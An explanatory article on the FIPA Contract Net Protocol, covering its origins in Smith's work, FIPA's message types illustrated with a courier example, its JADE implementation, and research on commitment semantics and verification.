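# The FIPA Contract Net Protocol and how autonomous agents use it to choose service providers

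## What a contract net is and where the FIPA standard came from

The FIPA Contract Net Protocol is a standard conversation by which one computer program finds another to do a job. The programs are software agents, which means each decides for itself how to answer the messages it receives. One agent, the initiator, announces a task. Other agents, the providers, offer to do the task or decline, and the initiator awards it to one or more of those that offered. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an international standards body for software agents, made the protocol a standard in December 2002. The computer scientist Reid Smith had come up with the idea more than twenty years earlier.

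Agents must agree on two things before they can hold a conversation like this. *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol* (Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, 2004) distinguishes the agent communication language, which specifies individual messages such as "I offer" and "I refuse", from the interaction protocol, which specifies the order in which they can be sent, such as the rule that an award can only follow an offer.

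### The connection problem

Smith first published on the contract net in a one-page conference paper, *The Contract Net* (1977). *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) gave the full account. It describes a network of processors, or nodes, working together on a problem that none of them has enough information to solve alone. The nodes break the problem into tasks as they work. Nodes with tasks must then find the most appropriate idle nodes to execute them, which Smith called the connection problem.

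Part of the connection problem is load balancing, since the network is slower if some nodes are idle while others have a queue. But Smith was thinking of AI problems in which a search produces many tasks, many of them lead nowhere, and nobody knows beforehand which procedure suits which task. It therefore matters a good deal which tasks get done and which nodes do them. An earlier network, the Distributed Computing System of the 1970s, already used a simple form of bidding. Its announcements gave only the name of a process and the memory it required, and a bid stated how much spare memory a node had, whereas Smith's messages could include any information relevant to the task.

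Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, argued against having one node hand out all the work, because requests for decisions would pile up faster than it could process them and its failure would bring down the whole system. Their model was a group of human experts with nobody in total control. An expert who meets a task outside their competence describes it to the others and chooses among the volunteers. Davis and Smith called this negotiation, meaning that information passes in both directions, each side evaluates it from its own perspective, and both must choose to agree, without haggling over terms.

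### Node 25 and node 42

Smith's worked example comes from a simulation of a distributed sensing system, a network spread over a wide area that keeps an updated map of vehicle traffic. Some nodes have plenty of processing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but little processing power. The processing nodes therefore announce a "signal task", which is to gather sensor data and extract the features of the signals. Smith calls the initiator the manager and the provider the contractor. Neither role is permanent, and a node can hold both at once for different tasks.

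Node 25 is one of the initiators. It broadcasts an announcement with four main parts:

- The task abstraction gives the type of task and node 25's own position.
- The eligibility specification limits bidding to nodes that have a sensor and are located in area A.
- The bid specification lists what a bid should contain, which is the bidder's position and the name and type of every sensor it has.
- The expiration time, 17:30 on 28 February 1979, is the deadline for bids.

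Node 42 has sensors and meets the conditions, but it waits before replying. Other initiators are also announcing signal tasks, and node 42 ranks the initiators by distance because communication with a nearby node is less likely to cause trouble. It submits its bid to the nearest one just before that initiator's deadline. The bid gives node 42's position and lists three sensors: S1 and S2, of type S, and T1, of type T. Node 25 collects bids and selects a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors. In its award to node 42, it specifies S1 and S2 as the sensors to use.

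One node judged the match by distance and the other by coverage, and neither needed to know the other's rule. Smith considered this one of the protocol's advantages. A central scheduler would have needed both rules, plus the positions and sensors of every node, before it could assign any tasks.

In Davis and Smith's longer version of the example, the signal task sits at the bottom of a hierarchy. A monitor node awards contracts for mapping whole areas, the area nodes award contracts for grouping related signals, and the grouping nodes announce the signal task. So node 25 is itself a provider to a node above it. The same procedure sets up the network for widely varying numbers and positions of nodes, which Davis and Smith thought useful where the available hardware is uncertain or likely to fail.

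### Fewer messages or less waiting

Most of Smith's detailed rules balance message traffic against delay. Only idle nodes may bid, and a node may submit at most one bid at each opportunity. This cuts traffic and makes a node less likely to bid for far more work than it can process. However, a node may still have several bids outstanding and win more than one. Bids are binding, so the node cannot refuse the extra awards. It queues them in the order received, which may leave the load across the network less even than it could have been.

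Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, as they could in the Distributed Computing System, but each transaction would then need at least one more message to acknowledge the award, and several more if one bidder after another refused. He also considered limiting each node to one outstanding bid, but a losing node would then sit idle until the deadline passed before it could bid again. Notifying losing bidders promptly would shorten that wait only if the initiator made its award before the deadline, and with several bidders per task it would probably increase traffic greatly. Smith's protocol therefore does not notify losing bidders. He described these choices as tentative, and FIPA later reversed the last one by adding an explicit rejection.

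The initiator can award the task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, without waiting for the deadline. If no bid is good enough by the deadline, it can accept the best one anyway, or wait and announce the task again.

An initiator may receive no bids because every suitable node is busy, because idle nodes are eligible but rank the task too low, or because no node in the network can do the task. Announcing the task again makes sense in the first two cases but not in the third, and the initiator can't tell from the lack of bids which case applies. Smith's solution was the immediate response bid. The initiator can require nodes to answer straight away, either with an ordinary bid or with one of three special replies: busy, ineligible or low ranking. If all the nodes are busy, the initiator waits. If all are ineligible, it can loosen its conditions. If all rank the task low, it can try again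 later, when the more attractive tasks may be finished, or do the work itself.

If the initiator already knows which node it needs, it can skip the announcement and send a directed contract, which is an award without bidding. The node that receives one has not offered to do the work, so in this case Smith did allow it to refuse, as long as it gave a reason.

The last extension reverses the procedure for heavily loaded networks, where idle nodes are scarce and most task announcements go unanswered and clog the channel. An idle node can instead broadcast a node-available message that describes its capabilities and the kind of task it will take. An initiator with a waiting task checks that the node and the task meet each other's requirements and, if they do, sends a directed award. In Smith's simulator, CNET, each node chose between the two methods based on how its own announcements had fared,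 a scheme he called rudimentary.

### Nodes with one purpose and one language

In Smith's protocol, nodes accept every message as true. The bidder checks its own eligibility. Node 25 chooses node 42 based on the sensors that node 42 lists, and a node that replies "busy" is assumed to be busy.

This was reasonable, because all the nodes belonged to one system with one job. Davis and Smith said they were building a system from scratch for a single task, and wanted to know how nodes "perfectly willing to accommodate one another" could work as an effective team. They set aside the problem of getting parties with conflicting aims to cooperate. A node gained nothing by winning a contract it could not carry out, and no node had an owner whose interests differed from those of the rest, so honesty was not in question. Much early work on cooperating agents made the same assumption. *Practical Negotiation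 Strategies* describes a line of research on agents that have similar or identical preferences about system-wide goals, and that interfere with each other only because each has a limited view.

Even when nodes are honest, their limited views can still lead to poor assignments. Davis and Smith give the case of two initiators, A and B, with one task each, and two nodes, X and Y, that bid on both. On a scale from 0 to 1, A rates X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, while B rates X at 0.8 and Y at 0.2. Both initiators prefer X. If A gets X and B gets Y, the ratings total 1.1, but the reverse assignment would total 1.6. A cannot work this out without B's ratings, and exchanging that much information before every award would bring back the delays and crowded channels that distributed control was supposed to avoid. Timing causes a similar loss, since a better bid may arrive just after the award. Davis and Smith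 accepted both losses and reported that imperfect matching had not seriously harmed performance in a small set of experiments. That is thin evidence, but they claimed only that the protocol finds an appropriate assignment, not necessarily the best one.

The nodes also shared what Smith called a "common internode language". It had a simple grammar and some general terms, such as "task" and "type", to which the designer of each application added words like "sensor". A new node that had only this language could join a running network, follow the announcements and request any procedures it lacked, without anyone linking it to the other nodes by hand. An initiator describes the provider it needs instead of naming it, so a newcomer that fits the description can bid at once. This openness is a large part of the protocol's appeal for agents that come and go, but it required someone to write the language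 into every node beforehand.

### How FIPA made it a standard

By the mid-1990s companies were building agents separately, so no single designer could give them all the same language. The idea of a standards body for agents dates from December 1995, according to *A guided tour to FIPA* (Chiariglione, 1997). Leonardo Chiariglione, of the Turin laboratory CSELT, was one of FIPA's first directors. FIPA's promoters reasoned that some agent technologies were mature enough to standardise and would be of little use until they were standardised. They cited MPEG, the standards group for digital audio and video, as proof that generic technology could be standardised successfully. Interested people met at Imperial College, London, in April 1996, and on 5 September representatives of five companies signed FIPA's founding papers in Geneva. The first applications FIPA chose were personal assistants, travel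 planning, audio-visual entertainment and broadcasting, and the management of telecommunications networks. Bellifemine, in *FIPA*, described the aim as a set of rules that would let a society of agents exist, operate and be managed.

In October 1997, *FIPA 97 specification* (Chiariglione, 1997) reported that FIPA's members had approved a first set of specifications, including an agent communication language, at a meeting in Munich. They had already decided that agents needed more than a language, and in January FIPA (1997) had asked for contributions to a library of general interaction protocols, arguing that protocols let an agent take part in cooperative work even if it has no formal model of the underlying language. The contract net was an obvious candidate because programmers had been adapting it for years. *Conceptual Introduction to AgenTalk*, for instance, mentions a version that distributed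 tasks among workstations on a local network.

FIPA (2000) explained the reasoning more fully in the specification for its protocol library. A designer can build agents that plan sensible conversations themselves by reasoning about the meanings of messages and their own goals and beliefs, but this requires very capable agents. The pragmatic alternative is to fix the pattern of the conversation in advance, so that a much simpler agent can take part by following it. Use of the library was optional, but an agent that used the name of a standard protocol had to behave as the specification required.

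FIPA's protocols did not cover lost messages, messages arriving out of order or other common faults. FIPA warned that two agents could both follow a protocol and still fail to work together unless their designers had agreed separately on how to handle these faults.

The contract net specification went through FIPA's usual stages, with a preliminary version dated 17 August 2000 and experimental versions from February and August 2001 (FIPA, 2001). To move past the experimental stage, a specification needed enough implementations and the approval of both the membership and FIPA's Architecture Board (FIPA, *Standard Status*). The contract net became a standard on 3 December 2002. FIPA (2002) calls it a "minor modification" of Smith and Davis's pattern, with added messages for rejection and confirmation. Smith's task announcement became the call for proposals, and the bid became the proposal.

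In June 2002, FIPA had 56 member organisations, including companies and universities from many countries. In March 2005 its members voted unanimously to join the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body that also publishes standards, and the society accepted FIPA as its eleventh standards committee on 8 June. A copy of FIPA's home page marked 2022 lists the committee as "currently not active", with its specifications still open for anyone to use.

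## The FIPA standard, message by message

The main text of FIPA's contract net specification, SC00029H, is four pages long. It covers an initiator that wants a task done and wants to optimise some aspect of it, usually the price. FIPA also mentions finishing as early as possible and sharing tasks out fairly.

In an invented example, an agent called Shop needs a crate carried from Leeds to Bristol and knows of ten courier agents, C1 to C10. Seven will offer to take the crate, three will decline, and one of the seven will get the job.

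### The call for proposals

Shop begins with a call for proposals, or cfp, which gives the task and any conditions. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
(cfp
  :sender          Shop
  :receiver        (set C1 C2 C3 C4 C5 C6 C7 C8 C9 C10)
  :content         "carry crate 17 from Leeds to Bristol;
                    state price and hours; price under £100"
  :protocol        fipa-contract-net
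  :conversation-id Shop-0042
  :reply-with      call-1
  :reply-by        10:00)
```

In a real message, the content would be in a formal language, and further fields would identify that language and the vocabulary. FIPA (2002) defined thirteen message fields. Only the message type, here cfp, is compulsory, but a conversation that follows a protocol needs several of the others.

The protocol field identifies the pattern Shop is following, so each courier knows which replies are possible. An agent may leave the field out, but FIPA warned developers that working without a protocol is "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

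The conversation-id distinguishes this negotiation from any others Shop is holding at the same time. It must be unique across all agents, and FIPA suggests joining the sender's unique name to a running number. Every reply carries the same identifier, which an agent can also use to look up past conversations in its records. Shop may use one identifier for all ten couriers, as here, or a separate one for each.

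The reply-by field sets the deadline for the next message only, so it limits how long the couriers have to answer, not how long the delivery may take. The deadline follows Shop's clock, so a courier whose clock runs slow can miss it while its own clock still shows time remaining.

Conditions in the call limit which proposals are suitable. In an example from FIPA's library of message types, the call is for a journey from Frankfurt to Munich by train, so the 10.45 express would be a compatible proposal but a flight would not. FIPA's formal definition of the cfp covers only proposals with a single variable, such as price, though FIPA noted that some negotiations would need several. Shop's call needs two because it asks for both a price and a time.

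### Proposals, refusals and 28 messages

Any number of couriers may propose, and the rest must refuse. C2 wants the job:

```
(propose
  :sender          C2
  :receiver        Shop
  :content         "carry crate 17 from Leeds to Bristol;
                    price £58; 8 hours"
  :protocol        fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id Shop-0042
  :in-reply-to     call-1
  :reply-by        10:30)
```

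The proposal is binding, so C2 acquires a commitment to carry the crate as soon as Shop accepts. (FIPA also defined each message formally, in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions.)

The protocol has no rule for how C2 arrives at its price of £58. Vidal's *Contract Net Task Allocation* gives marginal cost as a simple option. If c(T) is what it costs a provider to do a set of tasks T, its marginal cost for an extra task x is c(T + x) − c(T). Suppose C2 already has a van going to Bristol today at a cost of £150, and picking up the crate would raise that to £190. Its marginal cost is £40, so it makes a profit at £58. A courier with no other business in Bristol would have to charge enough to cover the whole trip.

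C8, C9 and C10 refuse. A refusal includes a reason. In FIPA's sample message, an agent declines to reserve a ticket because the customer's account doesn't have enough money. However, the sender can use a placeholder instead of a real reason, and the initiator may not understand even a real one. Smith's immediate response bids used fixed replies such as "busy", whereas FIPA made answering compulsory and left the reasons free-form. Shop therefore learns that three couriers have declined, but unless it shares a vocabulary for reasons with them, it can't tell which would be worth asking again in an hour.

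Shop can now accept one proposal, several or none. It sends the winners an accept-proposal message and the other bidders a reject-proposal message with a reason. An acceptance can also settle details that the proposal left open. In FIPA's example, one agent offers to hold a meeting at any time on Tuesday, and the other accepts on condition that the meeting is at 11.00.

When C2 has delivered the crate, it sends either inform-done, which reports only that the task is finished, or inform-result, which also gives the result. If it fails to complete the task, it sends failure.

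FIPA gave most of these counts a letter. In the example they come out as follows:

| Message | Sender | FIPA's letter | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| cfp | Shop | m | 10 |
| refuse | C8, C9, C10 | i | 3 |
| propose | C1 to C7 | j | 7 |
| reject-proposal | Shop | k | 6 |
| accept-proposal | Shop | l | 1 |
| inform-done, inform-result or failure | the winner | none | 1 |
| Total | | | 28 |

The number of answers to the call is n = i + j, which is 10 here. Each proposal gets an acceptance or a rejection, so j = k + l, and each winner sends one result. The total is m + n + j + l = 10 + 10 + 7 + 1 = 28 messages. This counts the call once for each courier that receives it, although Shop can write it as a single message with ten receivers.

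The number of messages depends mostly on how many providers the initiator asks. The negotiation would have taken 20 messages if all ten couriers had refused and 31 if all ten had proposed. With 100 couriers, 70 proposals and one winner, placing one crate would take 271 messages.

Nine of the 28 messages, the three refusals and the six rejections, are only used to turn someone down. Smith's nodes would normally have sent none of them. Because of these extra messages, Shop can stop waiting for couriers that have declined, and the losing couriers know they can offer their vans to somebody else.

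### How the scoring rule picks the winner

FIPA did not prescribe a way to compare proposals. Suppose the seven couriers offer these terms:

| Courier | Price | Hours | Price plus £3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | £40 | 20 | £100 |
| C2 | £58 | 8 | £82 |
| C3 | £90 | 4 | £102 |
| C4 | £60 | 10 | £90 |
| C5 | £70 | 7 | £91 |
| C6 | £45 | 24 | £117 |
| C7 | £85 | 6 | £103 |

Shop picks C1 if it considers only price and C3 if it considers only speed. If it adds £3 to the price for each hour of waiting, it picks C2, which is neither the cheapest nor the fastest. C1 wins whenever Shop values an hour at less than £1.50, C3 wins above £8, and C2 wins in between. The other four couriers can't win at any value.

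Putting a price on an hour may be difficult, so Shop might instead rescale both columns from 0 for the best offer to 1 for the worst, and take the average. C2 still wins, with 0.28 against 0.35 for C4. But under this rule, a losing offer can change the winner. If C6 had quoted 100 hours instead of 24, it would still have lost, but it would have stretched the time scale so far that the gap between 8 and 20 hours hardly counted, and C1 would have beaten C2 by 0.08 to 0.20. An owner with two courier agents could exploit this by having one make a hopeless offer to help the other. Adding £3 per hour is safe from this particular trick, because each courier's score depends only on its own offer.

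The couriers may know none of this when they bid. FIPA did not require the initiator to reveal how it will choose, so C3 may not know whether its four-hour delivery will help its bid.

### Answers that come late or never

Couriers are supposed to answer, but C9 might crash before answering. FIPA says it includes a deadline because Shop could otherwise wait indefinitely in such a case. The initiator automatically rejects any proposal that arrives after the deadline, giving lateness as the reason. If C7's proposal arrived late, at 10:05, the negotiation would still take 28 messages, because C7 would get a rejection either way.

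Other messages can also have a reply-by time, but FIPA specifies a consequence only for missing the deadline in the call for proposals. C2 asks in its proposal for an answer by 10:30, perhaps because its van leaves then. If Shop sends its award at 11:00, the specification does not settle whether C2 is still bound by its offer. Shop can also put a reply-by time on its acceptance to show when it expects the result, but there is no rule for a result that never arrives.

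### Misunderstandings and cancellations

An agent can answer any message with not-understood, the one message type every FIPA-compliant agent has to support. C9 might send it because it does not recognise the vocabulary in Shop's call. Shop can then assume that C9 has not acted on the call.

FIPA was vague about what should happen after a not-understood message. The message "may" terminate the whole conversation, which may in turn cancel any commitments made along the way. FIPA added that this might not be appropriate in a contract net, since other providers may be carrying on normally, and that the initiator must evaluate each response separately. This is sensible when C9 can't understand the call for proposals. It works less well if C2 wins and then answers the award with not-understood, because on a literal reading C2's commitment might lapse. Any provider that regretted its offer could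 then get out of it by sending the same reply.

Only the initiator may cancel. FIPA added the cancellation procedure in November 2002, a month before the specification became a standard. Shop sends a cancel message with the original conversation-id, and C2 replies with inform-done if the interaction is over, or failure if the cancellation did not work. According to FIPA, cancel means roughly that the initiator has lost interest and that the interaction should end in a way acceptable to both sides.

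An agent sends a cancel message to say that it no longer wants an action done. FIPA distinguished this from wanting the action not to happen, so a cancel message is not an order to stop. If Shop wants the van to turn round, it has to send a separate request, which C2 is free to ignore.

A provider has no cancel message, so it can't withdraw a proposal while it waits for an answer. If it wins and then can't deliver, the only message it can send is failure. FIPA defined failure as a report that the agent considered the task feasible and attempted it, but did not complete it. That describes a courier whose van breaks down on the motorway, but it poorly describes one that never sets out because it promised the same van to two customers.

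### More than one round

The iterated contract net, specification SC00030H, lets the initiator try for better offers. After the first set of answers, Shop can either make its awards as before or send a revised call to some bidders and reject the others. The process ends when Shop accepts at least one proposal or rejects them all without issuing another call, or when every provider refuses.

Suppose Shop rejects four couriers and asks the other three, C2, C4 and C5, to do the job for less than £55. All three send new proposals, and Shop accepts one and rejects two. The total is now 34 messages, six more than before, because each of these couriers received one extra call and sent one extra answer. In general, a further round with l providers adds 2l messages if they all propose again.

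The letters j, k and l have different meanings in the SC00029H and SC00030H diagrams. In SC00029H, j counts proposals, k counts rejections and l counts awards. In SC00030H, j counts refusals, k counts proposals and p counts awards.

The protocol sets no limit on the number of rounds, but extra rounds carry some risk for the initiator. If C2 refuses the revised call, FIPA provides no step for Shop to go back and accept the original £58, so hard bargaining can lose it the best courier. A courier that expects a second round also has a reason to start with a high price. Researchers working on chemical emergencies later compared the iterated version's performance with that of alternatives.

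### The two roles in JADE

JADE, a toolkit for building agents in Java, began at Telecom Italia's research laboratory. It includes code for both sides of the contract net, so a programmer writes only the code that makes the decisions.

On Shop's side, the programmer would extend JADE's *ContractNetInitiator*, which sends the messages, sorts the replies and keeps track of the deadline. At fixed points it runs methods that the programmer fills in:

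- `prepareCfps` returns the calls to send.
- `handlePropose` runs each time a proposal arrives.
- `handleAllResponses` runs once, when all the answers are in or the deadline has passed. The programmer puts the acceptances and rejections in a list, and JADE sends them.
- `handleInform` and `handleFailure` run when a winner reports back.

The programmer puts the scoring rule in `handleAllResponses`. For Shop, this would be a few lines that add £3 per hour to each price, accept the lowest total and reject the rest. JADE has no default rule, and these handling methods do nothing unless the programmer overrides them.

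A programmer can also judge proposals one at a time in `handlePropose` and call `skipNextResponses` to ignore answers that have not yet arrived. This restores the early award that Smith allowed, whereas FIPA's text places evaluation after the deadline.

The provider's side is simpler. In JADE, `handleCfp` runs when a call arrives, and C2 would use it to work out its price and return a proposal or refusal. `handleAcceptProposal` runs if C2 wins, and C2 would use it to arrange the delivery and return the result. For the iterated version, the initiator calls `newIteration` from `handleAllResponses`, and the provider uses JADE's *SSIteratedContractNetResponder*.

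The programmer's guide to JADE also shows how to cap a provider's workload. Each copy of the older provider code handles one contract net at a time and then goes back to waiting, so an agent that runs two copies can carry out at most two such tasks at once. The limit is crude because it ignores how big the tasks are.

JADE departs from the standard by leaving late proposals unread in the initiator's message queue, so a late courier gets no rejection. If the programmer forgets to set a reply-by time, JADE waits forever, which FIPA introduced the deadline to prevent. JADE's developers left cancelling out of the contract net, saying that FIPA had not specified it clearly enough. The user guide for Jadex, another agent toolkit, covers FIPA's cancel procedure and a way for a provider to leave a conversation, which FIPA did not offer.

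Telecom Italia developed JADE up to version 4.5, and a community project has since taken it over. EnFlex.IT publishes a maintained copy of the code as version 4.6.1.

### What FIPA left to the designer

FIPA called the contract net a pattern for a simple type of interaction and expected that designers would almost certainly have to elaborate on it. The standard leaves out the scoring rule, the bidding rule and several other things that a real customer would care about.

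Shop already had the names of ten agents to ask when it started, and the protocol has no step for finding them. FIPA covers this separately with the directory facilitator, a directory in which agents register their services.

**Payment.** The £58 in C2's proposal is a condition of the deal, but the protocol has no message for requesting, making or confirming a payment. Shop and C2 must arrange payment separately, including whether it comes before or after delivery.

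**Penalties.** A failure message ends C2's part of the conversation without penalty. Accepting C2's proposal created a commitment, but FIPA did not provide for a deposit, a fine or a record of broken commitments.

**Checking the result.** Inform-done is C2's own report that it did the job. Shop has no message for confirming or disputing it, so the messages are the same whether the crate is in Bristol or still in Leeds.

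A related problem arises when a task has several winners. Paurobally and colleagues examined a version of the contract net drawn as a Petri net, a type of diagram for processes that run in parallel. They pointed out that if some winners succeed and others fail, the initiator cannot tell whether the whole process has succeeded. FIPA's specification has the same gap, because each winner reports separately. If Shop splits a larger load between C2 and C4 and only C2 delivers, Shop has to decide for itself whether half a load is useful.

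FIPA also listed some "real world issues" that it deliberately did not address, and all of them could come up in Shop's delivery. One is the effect of cancelling an action. If Shop cancels when the van is halfway to Bristol, the standard has no rule about who pays for the trip. Another is asynchrony, meaning that messages take time to arrive and can cross. Shop may send its cancellation just as C2 sends inform-done, and each then receives a message that makes no sense as a reply to its own. FIPA also left out abnormal termination. A courier program that crashes after winning can't send a failure message, so Shop receives no message.

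The last issue on the list is nested protocols. Suppose C2 has no van free and plans to send the crate by rail, so it issues its own call to three rail carriers. It needs their prices before it can answer Shop, so its deadline must be before 10:00. It then holds a binding offer from a rail carrier while it waits for Shop's decision, perhaps until 10:30. If C2 accepts the rail offer early and Shop chooses another courier, C2 has bought space for a crate it does not have. If it waits, the rail carrier has to keep the space free, and may have set an earlier deadline of its own. Chains like this were routine in Smith's sensing network, but all the nodes there worked for the same owner.

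## What the messages commit each agent to, and whether others can check

C2 takes on a commitment when Shop accepts its proposal, but the order of the messages does not define that commitment. FIPA (2002) addressed this with formal definitions in its Communicative Act Library, which describe what the sender believes and intends. This is a problem when the agents have different owners, because Shop cannot see what C2 believes.

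### Four messages in FIPA's logic

In this logic, `B_i p` means that agent i believes p, and `I_i p` means that i intends to bring p about. `Done(a, p)` means that action a has just taken place and that p was true just before. These terms can describe agents without minds. FIPA accepted that an agent's goals and intentions might be explicit data or only implicit in how someone wrote a Java program.

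The basic message is inform, by which agent i tells agent j that φ is true:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  precondition:     B_i φ  and  not B_i (j already has a view on φ)
  intended effect:  B_j φ
```

The sender must believe φ and must not think the receiver already has a view on it. The sender hopes the receiver will come to believe φ, but whether it does depends on how much it trusts the sender.

The negotiating messages build on this one. Let S be Shop, C be C2, and t be the terms of £58 and 8 hours. D(t) stands for `Done(<C, carry crate>, t)`, which means that C2 carries the crate on those terms.

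| Message | Formal content | In words |
|---|---|---|
| cfp | S asks C for the x such that `I_S D(x) ⇒ I_C D(x)` | Shop asks on what terms C2 will carry the crate if Shop wants it to |
| propose | C informs S that `I_S D(t) ⇒ I_C D(t)` | If Shop wants C2 to carry it on terms t, C2 will intend to |
| accept-proposal | S informs C that `I_S D(t)` | Shop wants C2 to carry it on terms t |
| reject-proposal | S informs C that `¬I_S D(t) ∧ r` | Shop does not want this, and r is true |

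In the rejection, r is the reason. The formula only requires Shop to believe r, and does not establish that r caused the rejection.

The commitment follows from the proposal and the acceptance together. If Shop's intention implies C2's, and Shop has the intention, then C2 intends to carry the crate. FIPA defined an intention as a goal that the agent keeps until it believes it has achieved the goal or can't. A better-paid load to Cardiff is therefore no reason for C2 to drop the job. But C2 is committed to its own goal, and the formula has no term for anything C2 owes to Shop.

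Paurobally and colleagues found a mistake in the definition of the proposal. Under the formula, C2 must intend the delivery as soon as Shop wants it, even if the acceptance hasn't arrived yet. In FIPA's written explanation, Shop informs C2 first, but the formula leaves out that step. Paurobally and colleagues changed the condition to `B_C I_S D(t)`, so that C2 intends the delivery once it believes that Shop wants it. They also objected that the formula for accept-proposal doesn't mention a proposal and would fit any message in which one agent tells another what it wants done.

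They regarded the rule against telling an agent something it already has a view on as a convention of human conversation, and dropped it. Read strictly, the rule would stop C2 from repeating an agreed price for the record.

### Why Shop can't check what C2 believes

Suppose C2 wins the job and later sends a failure message blaming a closed motorway. C2 may never have meant to go, which would mean it broke FIPA's rules when it made the proposal. Or it may have proposed sincerely, set out, and given up because it wrongly believed there was no way through. Shop receives the same messages in both cases.

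An agent that claims to conform must behave according to FIPA's definitions, but FIPA conceded that showing whether an agent does so "is not a problem which has been solved", and left it for further work. The specification also doesn't cover agents with a reason to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information, which excludes a good deal of ordinary commerce.

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh argued that defining messages by what agents believe and intend is unsuitable for most applications with several agents. The agents are autonomous and differ in design, so there is no uniform way to determine their beliefs and intentions.

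*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) treats conformance checking as a program verification problem. It is trivial to check a message's form, but checking its meaning requires proving that the program believes φ whenever it informs another agent of φ. Nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's kind of belief to a program. Finding a variable called `beliefs` in C2's code would not be enough, since the rest of the code might ignore it. *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages* (Wooldridge, 2000) describes the goal as a language for which an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms.

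Wooldridge's own solution in 1999 was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that depends only on the states of programs. A program's state is the point it has reached in its code and the values it has in memory. The program knows φ if φ is true in every situation the system could be in when the program is in that state. So C2 knows that its van is free if the van is always free when C2's program is in its present state. A verifier can prove this from the code.

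However, the verifier needs the code, and rival courier firms are unlikely to hand theirs over. Wooldridge also assumed synchronous messages, where a sender waits until the receiver takes the message. If C9 had crashed before the call for proposals, Shop would wait for it forever. Wooldridge presented the language as a proof of concept, not a serious candidate for use.

### Commitments on a public record

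Another approach defines messages by the obligations they create, which anyone who has the messages can work out. Flores and Kremer built a contract net this way in *A Principled Modular Approach to Construct Flexible Conversation Protocols*. Their basic unit is the social commitment, `SC(d, c, a)`, meaning that a debtor d is responsible to a creditor c for an action a. When C2 has the job, both agents' records contain `SC(C2, Shop, deliver)`.

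Agents add and remove commitments by making proposals and replying to them, under four rules:

- A proposal obliges the receiver to accept it, reject it or make a counterproposal.
- A reply removes that obligation.
- If a matching acceptance arrives in time, both agents add the commitment to their records, or remove it if the proposal was to remove it.
- Once a commitment exists, one agent, usually the one that has to act, must at some point propose to close it.

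The contract net then consists of three commitments. C2 commits to making a bid, Shop to evaluating it, and C2 to doing the work. For the crate, the obligations run as follows:

| Message | What is owed afterwards |
|---|---|
| Shop asks C2 to bid | C2 owes a reply |
| C2 agrees to bid | C2 owes a bid |
| C2 bids £58 and asks Shop to evaluate the bid | Shop owes a reply |
| Shop accepts the bid for evaluation | Shop owes an evaluation |
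| Shop sends its evaluation and awards the job | C2 owes a reply |
| C2 accepts the award | C2 owes the delivery and a report |
| C2 reports the delivery | Shop owes a reply |
| Shop accepts the result | Nobody owes anything |

Flores and Kremer trace the individual obligations only for the bidding stage. The later rows come from applying the same rules to the rest of their message sequence.

An agent can combine a reply with its next proposal, which reduces a successful negotiation to five messages, compared with four in FIPA's version. The extra message is Shop's acceptance of the result, and FIPA's protocol has no step for accepting or rejecting one. Here, if C2 reports a delivery but there is no crate in Bristol, Shop can reject the report, and the commitment stays on the record.

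C2 does not have to deliver unless it accepts the award, which it can reject. Its £58 bid is therefore not binding, although it would be under FIPA.

Flores and Kremer measured a protocol's flexibility by counting the different message sequences it allows between one initiator and one provider. They counted four for FIPA's protocol. Their own protocol allows 68 even if the agents automatically reject every counterproposal, and 1,935 if they can consider one at each step. But only 8 of the 68 end in success, and many of the others are different ways of saying no, so the count is a poor guide to how useful the protocol is.

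The clearer gain is that an arbitrator can tell from the messages that C2 owes a delivery, without knowing anything about C2's program. The arbitrator still needs a copy of the messages that both sides trust, and someone has to check whether the crate arrived. Flores and Kremer treat whether agents meet their obligations as a separate matter that involves trust, reputation and sanctions.

### Proofs about the contract net

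Even if both agents are honest, the protocol might leave them stuck or in disagreement. Modeling it as a Petri net can expose such faults. The net's tokens sit in places, and a transition can move them only when every place that feeds it holds a token. A deadlock is an arrangement of tokens in which no transition can move any of them.

Paurobally and colleagues found a deadlock in a Petri net that Nowostawski, Purvis and Cranefield published in 2001. If every provider refuses, the initiator can't finish or issue a revised call, because both steps require at least one proposal. The net also let the initiator accept and reject the same proposal, and let agents that had not won report completion. These faults are in the net rather than in FIPA's standard, under which a negotiation ends if every provider refuses. The criticisms cover only the net's structure, not lost or delayed messages.

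Paurobally and colleagues then described the protocol in a logic of programs, in which `[γ]A` means that A holds after process γ has run. Using their corrected message definitions, they argued for three results:

- **Termination.** After a call for proposals, every path leads to a closed state, in which the providers have refused, time has run out, the initiator has cancelled, or the winners have reported.
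- **A known outcome.** At the end, the initiator and each provider share a belief about whether that provider has done the job.
- **Consistent joint beliefs.** At each stage that several agents know about, there is something that all of them believe and none of them disbelieves.

The last result is weaker than it sounds because it still allows disagreement about other things. Just after the call for proposals, a shared belief that Shop has made the call is enough to satisfy it.

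All three depend on the strong assumptions that agents are sincere, receivers believe what they hear, every agent replies, and every message arrives. Paurobally and colleagues said FIPA's definitions already make these assumptions implicitly, and left relaxing them for future work. To argue that the protocol terminates, they went through the possible paths and showed that each step leaves the next one possible. This shows that the protocol doesn't block itself, but not that a real courier will take the next step.

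The proof of the result about outcomes assumes that the job is not done if the negotiation has timed out or the initiator has cancelled it. This is wrong if C2 has delivered the crate but its report is still on the way.

### A cancellation that crosses with the result

Suppose a message takes two minutes to travel between Shop and C2. Shop's customer withdraws the order, and at 13:59 Shop sends a cancel message. At 14:00, C2 unloads the crate in Bristol and sends inform-done.

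| Time | Event | Shop believes | C2 believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:59 | Shop sends cancel | The crate is on its way and Shop no longer wants it delivered | The crate is on its way and Shop wants it delivered |
| 14:00 | C2 delivers and sends inform-done | No change | The crate is in Bristol and Shop wanted it there |
| 14:01 | The cancel message arrives | No change | The crate is in Bristol and Shop no longer wanted it there |
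| 14:02 | Inform-done arrives | The crate is in Bristol and Shop no longer wanted it there | No change |

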